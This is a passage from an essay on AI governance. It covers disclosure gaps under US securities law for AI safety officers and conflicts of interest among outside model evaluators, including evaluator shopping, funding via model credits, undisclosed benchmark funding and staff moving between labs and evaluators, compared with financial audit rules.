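Even a large penalty would come long after the decisions that caused it. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. OpenAI will have released many more models by then. He may be able to act sooner under the commitments on safety oversight that OpenAI made to his office in 2025.

### What Anthropic has to tell investors

Now that Anthropic's shares trade on Nasdaq, US securities law requires it to describe its governance. The standard rules cover executives' pay, large shareholdings, family ties between directors and executives, and most dealings worth more than $120,000 between a company and its insiders. Investors can learn from its filings that the company's president is the chief executive's sister. OpenAI doesn't yet have to make the same disclosures because it isn't listed. TheWrap reported that it ruled out a listing in 2026,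 citing safety concerns.

A listed company has to state whether its chief executive also chairs the board and explain why that arrangement suits it, but no similar rule covers a chief executive who is also head of safety. If Amodei took over as Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic's lawyers would have to decide whether the change was important enough to investors to need disclosing.

The disclosure rules for dismissals have a similar gap. A listed company must announce within four business days that it has lost its chief executive, finance chief or certain other senior officers. This requirement doesn't cover a head of safety unless that person is also a director or one of the best-paid executives.

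Securities law also protects investors, not the public. If Anthropic made misleading claims about its safety work and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue. They would have no case over a danger that fell only on outsiders and never affected the share price.

### Conflicts of interest among the outsiders

An outside evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work has a reason to avoid annoying that developer, even if it is unpaid. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may sensibly raise only its most important objections, but the developer then has fewer to answer.

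A developer can also get gentler reviews even if no evaluator softens its findings. Suppose half of the available evaluators are strict and find a serious fault in 60% of reviews, while the rest find one in 20%. If a developer picked an evaluator at random each time, 40% of its reviews would report a serious fault. If it instead kept the same evaluator until that evaluator reported a fault, then picked a new one at random, it would keep a strict evaluator for fewer than two reviews on average and a lenient one for five. Over time, three-quarters of its reviews would come from lenient evaluators, and only 30% of all its reviews would report a serious fault.

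In Gujarat, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, so factories could no longer choose their own, and false reports fell sharply. A regulator could do the same for AI by charging developers a levy and choosing their evaluators from an approved list. This would be harder than in Gujarat because only a handful of organisations can currently do this work.

Developers can pay evaluators with free use of their models as well as with cash. One developer gave METR free credits, and thieves who stole an access key used up about $600,000 worth in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An evaluator that had to pay for its own use of models could probably run far fewer tests, so a developer could seriously harm it by withdrawing such credits.

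Funding is more worrying when it is secret. The research organisation Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, with money from OpenAI. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had seen many of the problems and answers, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know about OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch held back some problems to check the result, and later said it should have pushed harder to be open. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's score was false, but readers couldn't take the funding into account when they first saw the test.

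People also move between developers and outside evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. METR began inside a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI committee that can delay releases. Balesni worked at Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. These moves spread scarce expertise, and people who know a company's habits often ask better questions. But an evaluator who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer has a reason to soften criticism. Whole organisations can have the same incentive if a developer might buy them. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

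Apollo Research published its own rules on conflicts of interest in November 2025. Two months later it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can raise money from investors. Those investors may want it to win more business from developers.

US law deals with most of these problems for accountants who audit listed companies. Independent directors hire, pay and can dismiss the audit firm. The firm can't sell most kinds of consulting to the same client, and its lead partner has to leave the account after five years. Members of the audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client. Anthropic has to follow these rules for its financial audits, but they don't apply to anyone who checks its models.
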